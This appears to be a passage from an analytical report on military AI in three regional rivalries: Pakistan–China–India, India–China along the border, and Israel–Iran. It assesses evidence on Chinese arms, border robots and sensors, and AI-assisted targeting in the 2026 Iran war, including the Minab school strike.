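China's most important contributions to Pakistan's military AI so far are probably the aircraft, radars and satellites that produce data for it. Public sources contain little about what Chinese AI software Pakistan has. They are much clearer about weapons, although press reports often treat offers as deliveries.

| System | Purpose | Status by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
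| J-10C fighters with PL-15 missiles | Long-range air combat | Delivered; in service since 2022 and used in May 2025 |
| HQ-9 and HQ-16 missile systems | Air defence | Delivered before May 2025 |
| BeiDou | Satellite navigation | In use, reportedly including its restricted military signal |
| Imaging satellites | Surveillance | China built and launched one in 2018 and launched others in 2025 |
| 40 J-35 stealth fighters | Air combat and strike | Pakistani plan announced in June 2025 |
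| HQ-19 missile system | Defence against ballistic missiles | Chinese offer, announced by Pakistan in June 2025 |
| KJ-500 aircraft | Airborne early warning | Chinese offer, announced by Pakistan in June 2025 |
| J-20 stealth fighters | Air combat | Unconfirmed Indian report of November 2026 |

BeiDou gives Pakistan a way to guide missiles and drones without GPS, which the United States controls. Imaging satellites help planners find fixed targets and check damage after a strike. In May 2025, BrahMos cruise missiles hit Pakistan's air bases. Of the systems on offer, the KJ-500 would address that problem most directly, because its airborne radar can detect low-flying cruise missiles that the earth's curve hides from ground radars. The HQ-19 would do little against them, because China designed it mainly to stop ballistic missiles.

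Pakistan's purchase of the J-35 is less certain than many reports suggest. South Asian Voices writes that the Pakistani government confirmed its plan to buy the aircraft, but Defence Minister Khawaja Asif soon played the story down as media talk. A plan is also not a signed order. The claim that Pakistan will receive the J-20, a larger stealth fighter that China had not previously exported, is even weaker. *बार-बार हार कर भी नहीं सुधरा Pakistan!* (2026), an article in the Indian Hindi-language outlet Prabhasakshi, attributes the claim to intelligence reports and expects the first aircraft in January or February 2027.

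### Did China supply live intelligence?

On 4 July 2025 Lieutenant General Rahul Singh, a deputy chief of the Indian Army, said that China had given Pakistan live information during the fighting. For example, he said that during talks between the Indian and Pakistani directors of military operations, Pakistan revealed that it knew an important Indian weapon was ready for use and asked India to pull it back. He did not explain how India knew this information came from China. Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, called claims of outside support factually incorrect. China's foreign ministry said that its defence cooperation with Pakistan was not aimed at any third country.

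Others in India have made stronger claims. Rahul Gandhi alleged in parliament later that month that Pakistan founded CENTAIC with Chinese help and that the centre links the two countries' air forces through AI-powered data exchange, according to Zee News' *Operation Sindoor Fallout*. *Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, from CAPSS, an air-power institute in New Delhi, says that Pakistan "appeared to receive" real-time satellite intelligence and AI-backed targeting support through the centre.

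South Asian Voices found only local development, training and some research exchanges at CENTAIC, and no live links with China. This contradicts Gandhi and CAPSS, but not necessarily General Singh, because a Chinese officer could pass on a satellite image or a warning by secure telephone without connecting Chinese and Pakistani computers. A data link that fed Chinese sensor readings to Pakistani weapons would be a much bigger step, and would bring China close to taking part in the war.

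Neither side's evidence is strong. Pakistan could have learned about the Indian weapon from its own radars, intercepted signals or spies. Indian officers also had a reason to point to Chinese help, because it makes their losses in the air battle easier to accept. But the absence of visible links is only weak evidence that China didn't help. China and Pakistan are close partners with a common rival, so they probably shared some intelligence. There is no good public evidence that CENTAIC or any Chinese AI system helped to choose targets. In the one engagement that outsiders have reconstructed in detail, the targeting data reportedly came from a Pakistani radar aircraft.

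### Is there an AI arms race?

Mirza and Mujahid argue that India leads an AI arms race in South Asia and forces Pakistan to follow. They explain it as a security dilemma, in which one state arms for its own safety and its neighbour feels less safe and arms too. Their definition requires that neither side has malicious intentions, which is hard to claim of two states that bombed each other's air bases in 2025. Ordinary hostility may explain more of their behaviour than a security dilemma does.

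Still, worst-case readings of the other side's weapons are easy to find. Mirza and Mujahid describe India's drone swarm as able to attack any target, "specifically nuclear delivery vehicles". Joshi, writing about what seems to be the same system, lists its targets as tanks, artillery and infantry bunkers. The swarm has a range of about 50 kilometres, so it could threaten nuclear launchers only if Pakistan moved short-range missiles close to the border. But Pakistan developed such missiles for use against an invading army, so its concern has some basis.

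Good evidence of a race would be purchases that one government justified by citing the other's, and these are easiest to find in conventional weapons. Pakistan raised its defence budget by about 20 per cent in June 2025, a month after the ceasefire. In *Deterrence dynamics in South Asia*, the former Pakistani ambassador Akram (2026) writes that Pakistan held back its Babur and Shaheen missiles during the 2025 fighting because they can carry nuclear warheads and India might have misread a launch. He argues that the rocket force, as a separate conventional force, would let Pakistan answer India's missiles without that risk. He also recommends that Pakistan respond to India with drones, cyber systems and other emerging technologies, but this is not official policy.

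India has also reacted to the war. Ranjan writes that every infantry battalion is to receive a drone platoon, and presents this as a lesson from Operation Sindoor. Other purchases were under way before the war, though their timing makes them look like reactions to it. India had been developing a new stealth fighter for more than a decade when its defence minister approved the plan for building it in late May 2025, weeks after the ceasefire.

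The case is weaker for AI itself. Pakistan opened CENTAIC the year after India created its AI council, which fits the Pakistani account, but according to Dawn, the air chief talked at the opening about technology changing the nature of war. The Golden Eagle statement refers to "evolving regional security dynamics", which presumably means India. Indian officials are equally reluctant to name a target. Kumar reported that General Sahni said the army's AI tools were not directed at any specific country. However, defence officials have confirmed that the military used AI to identify enemy positions in Pakistan during Operation Sindoor, according to Business Today.

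India also has reasons to want its own language models that don't depend on Pakistan's AI programme. Business Today attributes this interest to India's dependence on foreign companies, and cites the dispute in early 2026 between the American developer Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses of Anthropic's models. Ranjan adds that chip export controls have shown how quickly a supplier can cut off technology. Gowri notes that India runs open models on Western cloud services and calls for a national replacement.

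When Indian analysts compare their country with a rival, it is usually China. Joshi writes that India is clearly behind the United States and China in AI and cannot realistically match China across the board. He recommends concentrating on a few capabilities that could deter a stronger opponent. BasisPoint Insight's *Meeting China's Militarisation of AI* puts China's military spending in 2025 at about $336 billion, against $92 billion for India. The Hoover Institution (2026) warns that India's success against Pakistan's Chinese-made equipment should not make it confident about facing China's own forces.

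Pakistanis have reason to doubt that this makes them safer, because a satellite or drone that India buys with China in mind works just as well over Pakistan. Akram is right that Pakistan cannot rely on India's intentions. He also argues, about nuclear weapons, that India's deployments must be aimed at Pakistan because China is too strong for India ever to risk a confrontation. That does not follow, because a weaker state has good reason to want a deterrent against a stronger one.

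Pakistan therefore reacts to India more than India reacts to Pakistan. India is concerned mainly with China, though it keeps enough capability to deal with Pakistan. This makes restraint between India and Pakistan hard to negotiate, since an Indian government would not give up a capability it wants against China in exchange for Pakistani promises alone.

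## India and China: a disputed border and an unequal AI competition

India's rivalry with China differs from the other regional rivalries because China is a great power in AI. If Washington and Beijing agreed to limit advanced AI, China would help write the rules and probably help enforce them, while keeping an army on India's northern border. Under a global system of chip licences like the one Hendrycks and colleagues propose, India might need the consent of China, its main military rival, to expand its data centres.

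Some Indian officers already worry about being on the weaker side of such a gap. Lieutenant General Dinesh Singh Rana heads the Strategic Forces Command, which manages India's nuclear weapons. According to RNA Media's *How Army Is Turning AI Into Battlefield Game-Changer* (2026), he warned at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that superintelligence could become a tool of coercion, as nuclear weapons were in the Cold War. He described the AI race as mainly between the United States and China, and called for an Indian doctrine on AI security.

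India could also benefit from promises that China makes to the United States about its own forces, since these should apply in Tibet as much as near Taiwan. The November pledge to keep humans involved in military AI decisions therefore covers only the Chinese side of the border. But Bessent's narrower version of the pledge applies only to major operations, and most clashes between India and China have been small.

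### From Galwan to the talks of November 2026

India and China have never agreed on their border. The Line of Actual Control (LAC) separates the territory each holds, but in many places the two armies disagree about where it runs. On the night of 15 June 2020, their soldiers fought in the Galwan valley in Ladakh, near the line's western end. They used clubs and stones because earlier agreements restrict the use of firearms there. Twenty Indian soldiers died, and China later acknowledged four deaths on its side. Both countries then sent tens of thousands of extra troops to the area.

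In October 2024, India and China agreed on patrols at the last two standoff sites in Ladakh. Relations then improved. India resumed tourist visas for Chinese citizens in July 2025, according to The Week's *China probably seeks to capitalise from deescalating tensions* (2025). Border trade restarted over the Nathu La pass in August 2026. Scroll reported that the Pentagon judged in December 2025 that China probably wanted to use the calm to stop India and the United States from growing closer. A Chinese official accused the Pentagon of sowing discord, according to Semafor's *Beijing accuses US of trying to undermine China-India ties* (2025). The Pentagon may well be right about the motive, but China would have reason to want a quiet border anyway while its main military concern is Taiwan.

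In 2026 the tension moved east, to Arunachal Pradesh, an Indian state that China claims. Residents had been seeing Chinese troops and graffiti there since July, according to *India-China Military Talks Focus On Arunachal Tensions* (Bhattacharjya, 2026). On 25 August the two governments agreed to add two meeting points for generals and two military hotlines. Corps commanders from the eastern sector met for the first time on 6 September, a few days before Xi visited New Delhi.

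Border confrontations continued after the agreement. In October the outgoing head of India's border police, Shatrujeet Singh Kapur, said that face-offs had taken place at several points and were continuing (Deshpande 2026, *India and China Hold the Line*). India's foreign ministry blamed Chinese troops for leaving agreed patrol routes, which China denied. Arunachal's chief minister, Pema Khandu, gave a less alarming explanation. He said that China does not recognise the McMahon Line, the boundary that India claims in this sector, so patrols from each side sometimes cross to the other (Sultan 2026, *Arunachal CM calls India-China border face-offs ‘transgression, not intrusion’*).

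The commanders held further talks in November. A source told Bhattacharjya that de-escalation was visible on the ground, though India still had many troops there. On 26 November China's defence ministry called the border "generally stable" and repeated its claim to Arunachal Pradesh (Li 2026, *China-India border situation ‘remains generally stable’*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times).

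### Sensors, drones and robots

Both armies use automated equipment near the LAC, but much of what they publicise has appeared only in exercises or exhibitions.

| System | Purpose | Status by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese robot dogs, some with rifles | Scouting, supply and assault | Used in exercises by all main formations facing India |
| Chinese sensors near the Bum La pass | Border surveillance | In use; role of AI unknown |
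| Chinese GJ-11 stealth drones | Reconnaissance and strike | Reported at an air base in Tibet |
| About 140 Indian surveillance systems | Live monitoring | In use on the Chinese and Pakistani borders |
| Indian tool for predicting build-ups | Early warning | Used at least once, according to an Indian general |
| American V-BAT drones | Surveillance | Bought by the Indian Army |
| About 100 Indian robot dogs | Surveillance and supply | Deployed in 2024 |
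| Indian avalanche and landslide software | Safety and logistics | Exhibited in February 2026 |
| Indian Mandarin translation devices | Talking to Chinese patrols | Advertised; little evidence of use |

*Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World* (Younten, 2026) gives the fullest account of the Chinese robots, drawing on Chinese military websites and social media accounts. In January 2025 a unit in Xinjiang used robot dogs to carry supplies past simulated road damage. That July another unit took a robot dog on a drill at 5,300 metres to scout a mock enemy barracks. In December robots cleared mines, scouted and fired weapons in a drill in Tibet. In February 2026 a brigade of the 77th Group Army, which would reinforce the border in a crisis, trained with rifle-carrying robots.

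Younten's conclusion that the Himalayan robot arms race is "no longer a forecast" goes too far. The drills are good evidence that every main formation has tried the robots, but not that any formation has them in large numbers or sends them on patrol along the LAC. Younten acknowledges that all his primary sources come from Chinese state media or the Chinese military, which have reason to exaggerate. The robots' batteries reportedly last less than five hours, and Shanshan Mei at RAND found that many Chinese units lack the skill and confidence to use autonomous systems in combat. Younten also describes a robot tested in April 2026 as carrying an acoustic weapon, but the headline of the Chinese report he cites describes a large loudspeaker that played the signal to charge.

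It is unclear how much AI these machines contain. A robot dog needs sophisticated software to keep its balance on rocks, but a soldier may still steer it and fire its rifle by remote control. According to Younten, under Chinese doctrine unmanned systems support human-controlled forces and do not make decisions themselves. Chinese military buyers have tried to obtain Nvidia chips for a robot dog, which suggests they want it to recognise objects, and perhaps people, by itself.

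Other Chinese equipment has a clearer military purpose but no clearer connection to AI. Janes reported that state television footage shows two new sensor systems at a post 4,400 metres up near Bum La, where the two armies fought in 1962. Defence Security Asia's *China Deploys GJ-11 “Sharp Sword” Stealth Drones to Tibet*, a less reliable source, places the drones at Shigatse, about 145 kilometres from the Indian state of Sikkim. In *PLA Drone Threat & India’s High-Altitude Procurement Reforms*, the retired Indian naval officer Verma (2026) warns against counting such aircraft one by one. He argues that the real danger is a connected system, in which drones at every level from the infantry section upwards supply information for the same decisions. AI would be most useful in a system like this, but outsiders cannot tell from photographs of the aircraft whether the system works.

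India has 140 AI-based surveillance systems that send live pictures from its borders with China and Pakistan, according to Banerjee's *140 artificial intelligence-based systems along border to keep watch on China, Pak*. The Line of Control with Pakistan and the Line of Actual Control with China are together about 4,200 kilometres long, so the systems would be 30 kilometres apart if the army spaced them evenly. They can therefore watch important passes and valleys but not the whole line. Drones could fill some of the gaps. In January 2026 the army bought V-BAT drones from the American company Shield AI, with software that lets them operate autonomously (OECD, *Indian Army Procures Autonomous V-BAT Drones with AI Software for Border Defense*, 2026). India has also been preparing a drone order worth over $2 billion with domestic manufacturers, partly for the Chinese border, according to DW.

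In the boldest Indian claim, Rana said that when he commanded a corps on the LAC, a cheap Indian-made AI tool detected signs of an "unprecedented" Chinese move in Arunachal Pradesh and helped predict its timing. The army positioned its troops in advance and suffered no casualties. His account is more specific than most official claims about military AI, and he was the officer in charge. But without a date or a count of the times the tool was wrong, nobody outside the army can judge whether it was reliable or was right once by chance.

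IANS's *India signals shift to AI-driven warfare after India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) relays a report that a new tool detects build-ups along the LAC with about 94 per cent accuracy, before tents or equipment appear. This figure is even harder to assess, because ThePrint gave the same percentage in October 2025 for locating Pakistani equipment. The IANS article also describes an army program called SAM-UN as an upgrade for old tanks, whereas the army, in The Tribune's *India AI Summit gives a glimpse of artificial intelligence systems in use*, lists it as mapping software for planning missions, so the 94 per cent may be a mistake too.

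Even if the 94 per cent figure is right, it could mislead a commander. Suppose the tool checks 1,000 stretches of border, ten of which have a real build-up, and is right 94 per cent of the time whether or not a build-up is present. It would find about nine of the ten and raise about 59 false alarms, so only one alarm in seven would be real. Sending a drone to check each alarm would do little harm, but if officers send troops, the Chinese side may see an Indian build-up and respond to it.

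### Roads, troops and warning time

There is a good case that AI hardly matters on this border. Soldiers fought at Galwan with low-tech weapons. The October 2024 patrol arrangement ended a standoff of more than four years without any provisions on robots or autonomous systems. In 2026, as far as the public record shows, local people were the first to notice the Chinese soldiers in Arunachal Pradesh, and generals then calmed the situation through talks.

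China's most important advantage is also physical. CCAS's *Implication of China’s Post-Doklam Military Buildup Near The Indian Borders* (2026) describes five layers of construction in Tibet since 2017: highways, railways, airports and heliports, border villages, and large dams. China has also added new units, sensors and radars. In 2020 the 76th Group Army moved hundreds of tanks and other weapons into Tibet, which it could not have done without roads, whatever software it had.

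Roads and troops are much more useful to an army that knows where to send them. According to DW, the 2020 standoff showed how hard it was for India to keep constant watch over high mountains. A day's warning might let India occupy a ridge before Chinese troops reached it, if a road led there. If Rana's account is accurate, this is roughly what happened in Arunachal Pradesh. AI can therefore make infrastructure more useful, but cannot replace it.

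Indians disagree about how much technology could offset China's greater strength. Kapur said that India could not match China's conventional forces and should instead develop options such as drones. Deshpande objected that numbers matter less in Arunachal Pradesh, where the LAC crosses thick vegetation, deep ravines and remote passes. He added that troops who are ready to fight have already shown India's resolve. Thick vegetation also hides soldiers from drones, so Kapur's proposal would probably work better on the bare plateau of Ladakh than in Arunachal Pradesh, where the latest trouble occurred.

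AI would matter more if armed robots joined patrols. Indian and Chinese soldiers have met face to face many times and usually separated after shouting, pushing or holding up banners. A robot has no obvious equivalent to these gestures, and if one fired, the other side could not tell at once whether an officer had ordered the shot, a hacker had caused it or a program had failed. For this reason, Younten recommends an agreement on autonomous systems along the Line of Actual Control. There is no public report of an armed robot at a face-off, so the agreement would be a precaution.

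### China's pressure on Indian technology

China can also hurt India's technology industries without using military force. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones, had told more than 300 Chinese engineers to leave its Indian factories. Earlier reports said that Chinese officials were discouraging companies from sending skilled workers and specialised machinery to India. Because Beijing did not announce a ban, the pressure was easy to deny and hard to contest.

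Rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, gave China a more formal kind of leverage. In April 2025, as part of a trade dispute with the United States, China began to require export licences for seven of them and for magnets that contain them. The rule covered every country, and Indian carmakers soon warned of shortages. Drone motors also need strong magnets. India had to ask China for relief, and in August 2025, according to Indian officials, Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi promised to address India's needs for rare earths, fertiliser and tunnelling machines.

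The evidence on hacking is more contested. The American security company Recorded Future reported in February 2021 that a group linked to China had targeted India's power sector. In April 2022 it reported intrusions at seven centres that manage electricity in northern India, near the disputed border in Ladakh. China denied involvement. Power-grid data has little commercial value, so the hackers may have been preparing for possible sabotage, but nobody has shown that they tried to damage an Indian AI project. StratNews Global's *China Is Preparing to Control India, Not Fight It* argues that Beijing combines cyber operations, space surveillance and logistics to weaken India without a war. That argument fits several of these episodes, though some, like the rare-earth rule, have simpler explanations.

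India began restricting Chinese companies before most of this pressure. In April 2020 it required government approval for investment from countries with which it shares a land border. It banned 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok, two weeks after the Galwan clash, and in May 2021 it left Huawei and ZTE out of its 5G trials. In February 2025 the defence ministry cancelled contracts for 400 supply drones, intended largely for the LAC, because they contained Chinese parts. The security reason was sound, since someone with hidden access to a drone's electronics could locate or disable it, but the troops who needed the drones had to wait for others.

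India has also turned to the United States. The two governments started an initiative on critical and emerging technologies in January 2023 and replaced it with a similar one, called TRUST, in February 2025. A year later India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. American help reduces India's exposure to China but makes India dependent on the United States, which can withhold chips and drone software just as China can withhold magnets.

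### From Washington to Islamabad

*The Strategic Chain* (Einhorn and Sidhu, 2017), a Brookings Institution study written with former officials and scholars from four nuclear-armed countries, explains why limiting American and Chinese weapons might matter to India and Pakistan. China arms mainly against the United States, India against China as well as Pakistan, and Pakistan against India. If the United States improves its missile defences, China may build more missiles to be sure that some would get through. India may then expand its forces, and Pakistan may respond to India.

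Restraint could follow the same route. Participants in the study suggested that India and Pakistan might accept some kinds of restraint only if the United States and China showed restraint first. Even if that is right, American and Chinese restraint might not be enough to persuade them.

A limit on one country's AI will lead a rival to accept limits only if it removes something the rival fears. A cap on the computing power used to train frontier models probably wouldn't do this for India, because the robots, drones and sensors in Tibet can run on much smaller models. India would therefore keep its surveillance systems, and Pakistan would see no change in India.

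A ban on armed robots would have a better chance. In October 2025, Chinese forces used the same type of armed robot in a landing exercise aimed at Taiwan, according to Younten. If an agreement with Washington removed these robots from the whole Chinese army, India would face fewer of them and have less reason to arm its own robot dogs. The effect would probably not extend to Pakistan, which worries far more about Indian missiles and drones than about machines that carry supplies up mountains.

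China also has reasons to arm against India that do not depend on the United States. The Sunday Guardian reports that, according to the Pentagon, Beijing counts its claim to Arunachal Pradesh among its "core interests", alongside Taiwan. Robots are attractive in Tibet partly because soldiers from lowland China get ill at high altitude. Better relations with Washington would remove neither reason, and a settlement over Taiwan might even free Chinese forces for the Himalayas.

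Countries also don't always react to a rival's weapons. Rajesh Rajagopalan, an Indian political scientist, wrote in a paper for the Brookings project that India had not answered Pakistan's short-range nuclear missiles with similar ones because it saw its own nuclear weapons purely as a means of retaliation. Governments can ignore a rival's purchases if their own strategy doesn't require a response, so the chain describes likely pressures rather than inevitable reactions.

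The four countries are also connected in ways that a simple chain leaves out. Stimson Center's *The China-India-Pakistan Triangle* argues that India's relations with Pakistan and with China cannot be understood separately. During an earlier border standoff, some commentators feared that Pakistan would take advantage, while others expected Chinese pressure to push India towards the United States. China had delivered 20 J-10C fighters to Pakistan by May 2025, and the United States sells drones to India. An agreement limiting only the great powers' own forces would not restrict these sales.

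India would therefore want an agreement to cover Chinese forces in Tibet and Chinese exports to Pakistan, not just the largest training runs. It can do little to insist on this at present, because the AI dialogue and incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September include only the United States and China.

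## Israel and Iran: AI-assisted targeting against a sanctioned AI sector

Israel and Iran have fought two wars since June 2025, and the second was not over in December 2026. The second war offers the best evidence so far of large-scale AI-assisted targeting in a war between regional rivals. But most of that evidence concerns the United States, which fought alongside Israel, so AI's effect on Israel's own campaign is harder to judge. Iran had little comparable software and relied on missiles, drones and its position beside the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passed before the war.

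### From the twelve days to the Hormuz crisis

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, air defences and military commanders. Iran answered with missiles and drones. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and a ceasefire two days later ended the Twelve-Day War.

The United States and Israel jointly attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, during negotiations over its nuclear programme. Their first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, whose son Mojtaba succeeded him. Iran fired at Israel, American bases and Gulf states, and blocked trade through the Strait of Hormuz.

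A two-week ceasefire began on 8 April, and Washington extended it indefinitely on 21 April. In June Israel and Iran exchanged strikes again until President Trump intervened, according to The Irish Times' *Israel and Iran end latest outbreak of fighting* (2026). On 17 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war, but the ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after Iran attacked commercial ships. In early December the crisis in the strait continued, Washington was trying to isolate Iran economically, and Israel was fighting Iran's Lebanese ally Hezbollah.

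### From raw data to a strike

AI-assisted targeting uses different software for different steps. First, satellites, drones and listening posts collect images, radio signals and telephone records, usually far more than analysts could examine. Image-recognition software then labels objects in the images, such as a lorry that might carry a missile. A fusion program then combines reports from all these sources, as India's Akashteer does with radar tracks. If a satellite photographs the lorry at noon and an aircraft picks up a military radio beside it an hour later, the program can put both reports in one entry.

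Next, the software or an analyst compares the entry with a database of known sites and may propose it as a target. Another program ranks the proposals and matches them with weapons. Israel's Fire Factory calculates munition loads, assigns thousands of approved targets to aircraft and drones, and suggests a schedule, according to the Arab Reform Initiative's *AI and the US-Israel-Iran War*. Officers are supposed to check the evidence and the risk to civilians before a commander approves a strike. After the strike, new images help officers decide whether to strike again.

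AI can speed up every step before approval, so each proposal gets less attention unless the armed forces also add people to check the results. Reviewers may also trust a machine's recommendation too readily, a tendency called automation bias. The Arab Reform Initiative considers this very likely in the Iran war because of the number of strikes, although it acknowledges that nobody outside the two armed forces knows how much checking people did.

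The American system is Maven, which began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to recognise objects in drone footage. The software company Palantir now supplies its main program, the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images with data on American troops and munitions. Claude, Anthropic's language model, helps interpret the results and presents them in a form officers can use. Amazon's cloud service provides the storage and computing power.

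Accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Both accounts may describe the same process, since a point of interest can become a target once officers have checked it. In early 2026 the Pentagon ordered its forces to phase out Anthropic's products over six months because the company would not allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

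Israel's best-known systems come from the war in Gaza. The Gospel proposes buildings and equipment as targets, while Lavender marks people as suspected militants based on their contacts, movements and communications. A third program, Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when a marked person entered the family home. According to Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* (2026), a team of officers might once have found 50 targets in a year, while the Gospel can produce 100 in less than two weeks. That would be at least fifty times as fast, though these figures don't measure the quality of the targets.

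Lavender reportedly marked as many as 37,000 Palestinian men, and an internal Israeli review put its accuracy at 90 per cent. Dawn concludes that it wrongly listed about 3,700 people, but that figure is just a tenth of the total. Nobody has published a count of actual mistakes. Officers sometimes spent as little as 20 seconds on each name. The Israeli army has described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and denied that it uses AI to identify militants.

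The Arab Reform Initiative found no documented proof that Israel used these systems in Iran, though it thinks the pace of the attacks suggests Israel used something similar. The systems would not transfer easily, because Lavender depends on detailed records of a whole population's phones and contacts. Israel can collect these much more fully in Gaza than in Iran, a country of some 90 million people more than 1,000 kilometres away.

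The evidence that Israel used other AI tools against Iran is stronger. The Associated Press reported in June 2025 that Israeli intelligence had used AI to sort data on Iranian commanders and sites before the attack that month. In November 2020 Israeli agents killed the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh with a machine gun that an operator fired by satellite link, and software reportedly corrected for the signal delay. Both cases depended on spies who had already learned a great deal about the targets.

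### Counting targets

Reports on the 2026 war often treat strikes, targets struck and targets suggested as the same thing. Small Wars Journal's *The Iran War* (2026) links the intensity of the first days to the "massive use" of AI and gives some of the most widely quoted totals.

| Period from 28 February | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 12 hours | 900 | American strikes | Dawn |
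| First day | More than 1,000 | Targets struck by American forces | Small Wars Journal |
| First day | About 1,000 | Targets suggested by Maven with Claude | The Decoder |
| First four days | More than 4,000 | Targets struck by American and Israeli forces | Small Wars Journal |
| First two weeks | 6,000 | Targets struck by American forces | US military |
| Not stated | About 10,000 | Targets struck with Maven's help | Arab Reform Initiative, citing the journalist Katrina Manson |

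Nobody has shown that the targets AI suggested match the targets the Americans hit, so the two first-day figures don't establish that AI chose them all. Officers may have rejected many suggestions and struck other targets that had been in their files for years.

Dawn overstates the role of AI when it claims that people could not have organised the first wave by traditional planning. According to Small Wars Journal, the first day had almost twice as many strikes as that of the Iraq War in 2003, so American planners managed more than 500 strikes in a day without modern AI. Better weapons and the long military build-up before the attack could each account for part of the increase.

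AI probably made more difference once the war had begun, when planners had to find mobile launchers and decide what to hit next. If American forces hit 1,000 targets on the first day and 6,000 in two weeks, their pace fell to an average of fewer than 400 a day after the first day. Finding targets may no longer have limited the pace.

### The Minab school

On the first morning of the war, an American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and a second missile hit it later. The attack killed about 156 people, 120 of them children. Trump at first blamed Iran, but a preliminary military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible. The Washington Post (2026) reported that an intelligence error on the target list was the probable cause.

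The school building was once part of a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that a wall went up between 2013 and 2016 to separate the two, and that the school later added playgrounds and bright paint. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target, according to the legal website Just Security.

American officials missed at least two chances to correct the label. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site but noted them in a tool that was not connected to the target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited by The Decoder. The software for preparing targets also warned users to recheck old intelligence. Sources told CNN that officials bypassed these warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

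The original mistake was therefore human, and it seems to be older than Maven. Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) cites a New York Times report that investigators examined whether AI was to blame, but that former officials and others familiar with the operation attributed the strike to human error. There is no public evidence that an AI system proposed the school as a target, though the Arab Reform Initiative writes as if one did and worked as designed.

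The best evidence that AI contributed came in September, when officials told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI was one of the failures behind the strike. They also mentioned gaps in information about the site, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and a rush to compile targets after Trump asked for an overwhelming attack. They did not explain what the software had done.

Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, consider it too narrow to ask only whether AI mistook the school for a military site. They have a point, because software can contribute to a disaster without misidentifying anything. It could copy an old label into a new strike plan within seconds, or produce so many proposals that nobody reviews each one properly.

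Proper checks were still possible even with AI. If rechecking a fixed site against recent satellite images takes an hour, 125 analysts could recheck 1,000 sites in one eight-hour day. The government itself largely caused the shortage of time and staff. AI might even have helped, since a program comparing old labels with new images could have flagged the playground.

Maven's published accuracy figures don't settle the matter either. According to Air Force Times, the system identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in bad conditions, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. These figures date from 2024 or earlier and measure how well Maven recognised objects in images, whereas the known error at Minab was an out-of-date label in a database.

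In July the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked the Pentagon in a letter why the school had stayed on the target list for years after an American intelligence warning. A United Nations mission concluded in September that the United States had aimed at the building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers told staff that the Pentagon's report would not appear before the 3 November elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which drew on Bloomberg. On 20 October Hegseth said the investigation was continuing and the results would come out in due course, according to RIA Novosti's *Хегсет* (2026).

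### Iran's AI sector under sanctions

Iran has many good engineers but very few advanced chips. The United States bans almost all technology sales to Iran, so Nvidia cannot legally ship its processors there and American cloud companies cannot rent them out to the Iranian government. Traders still bring in graphics cards bought in places such as Dubai, and shops in Tehran openly sell gaming cards. A few of these cards are enough to run a small open-weight model or to train a drone to recognise vehicles. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many data-centre chips Iran has obtained.

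Training a frontier model requires tens of thousands of chips, which are hard to gather by smuggling small lots, and a steady supply of electricity. Iran had regular power cuts even before the war. Its best-known public supercomputer, Simorgh, opened at Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran in 2021 with a speed of about half a petaflop, or 500 trillion calculations a second. Fewer than ten Nvidia H100 chips, released the following year, can match that speed at the same numerical precision.

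Iran's universities are much stronger than its computing resources. The American think tank MacroPolo traced the careers of researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019. About 3 per cent had taken their first degree in Iran, the same share as in Israel, but Iran was not among the main countries where the researchers worked. Graduates of Sharif University of Technology, the country's most selective engineering school, often leave for North America or Europe, where they find better pay, more computing power and more political freedom. Sanctions add to the problem by making advanced research harder in Iran.

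In March 2025 the Iranian government presented a prototype of a national AI platform developed with Sharif University. Officials said it used open-source software and would keep working if Iran lost its connection to the global internet. This is a sensible priority because foreign suppliers can cut Iran off at any time and its own government often shuts down the internet during protests. The platform was meant to provide AI services within Iran, and nothing published about it suggests an attempt to match the leading American or Chinese models.

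The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* argues that commercial AI has made military use easier for smaller states, because they can license a model instead of building one. American sanctions largely prevent Iran from licensing commercial models, so open-weight models are the obvious substitute.

Iran's most important drone, the Shahed-136, needs hardly any AI. Its crew enters the target's coordinates before launch, and it flies there using satellite signals and motion sensors. It cannot look for a target that has moved. Iran also has missiles and drones with seekers, which steer them towards heat or a radar reflection in the last part of the flight. Seekers give these weapons some autonomy, but they are decades older than modern AI. In 2023 Iranian commanders said AI helped plan the route of the Abu Mahdi, an anti-ship cruise missile, but outsiders have not verified this.

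The evidence of AI use is clearer in Iranian hacking. Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups used its Gemini model more than any other government-backed hackers it had detected, mainly for research, writing phishing messages and preparing propaganda. In October 2024, OpenAI had reported that CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to the Revolutionary Guard, asked ChatGPT about industrial control systems. Both companies found that their models saved the hackers time but gave them no important new abilities. Models have improved greatly since then, so these reports are a poor guide to what Iranian hackers can do now. During the 2026 war, internet blackouts inside Iran limited their attacks.

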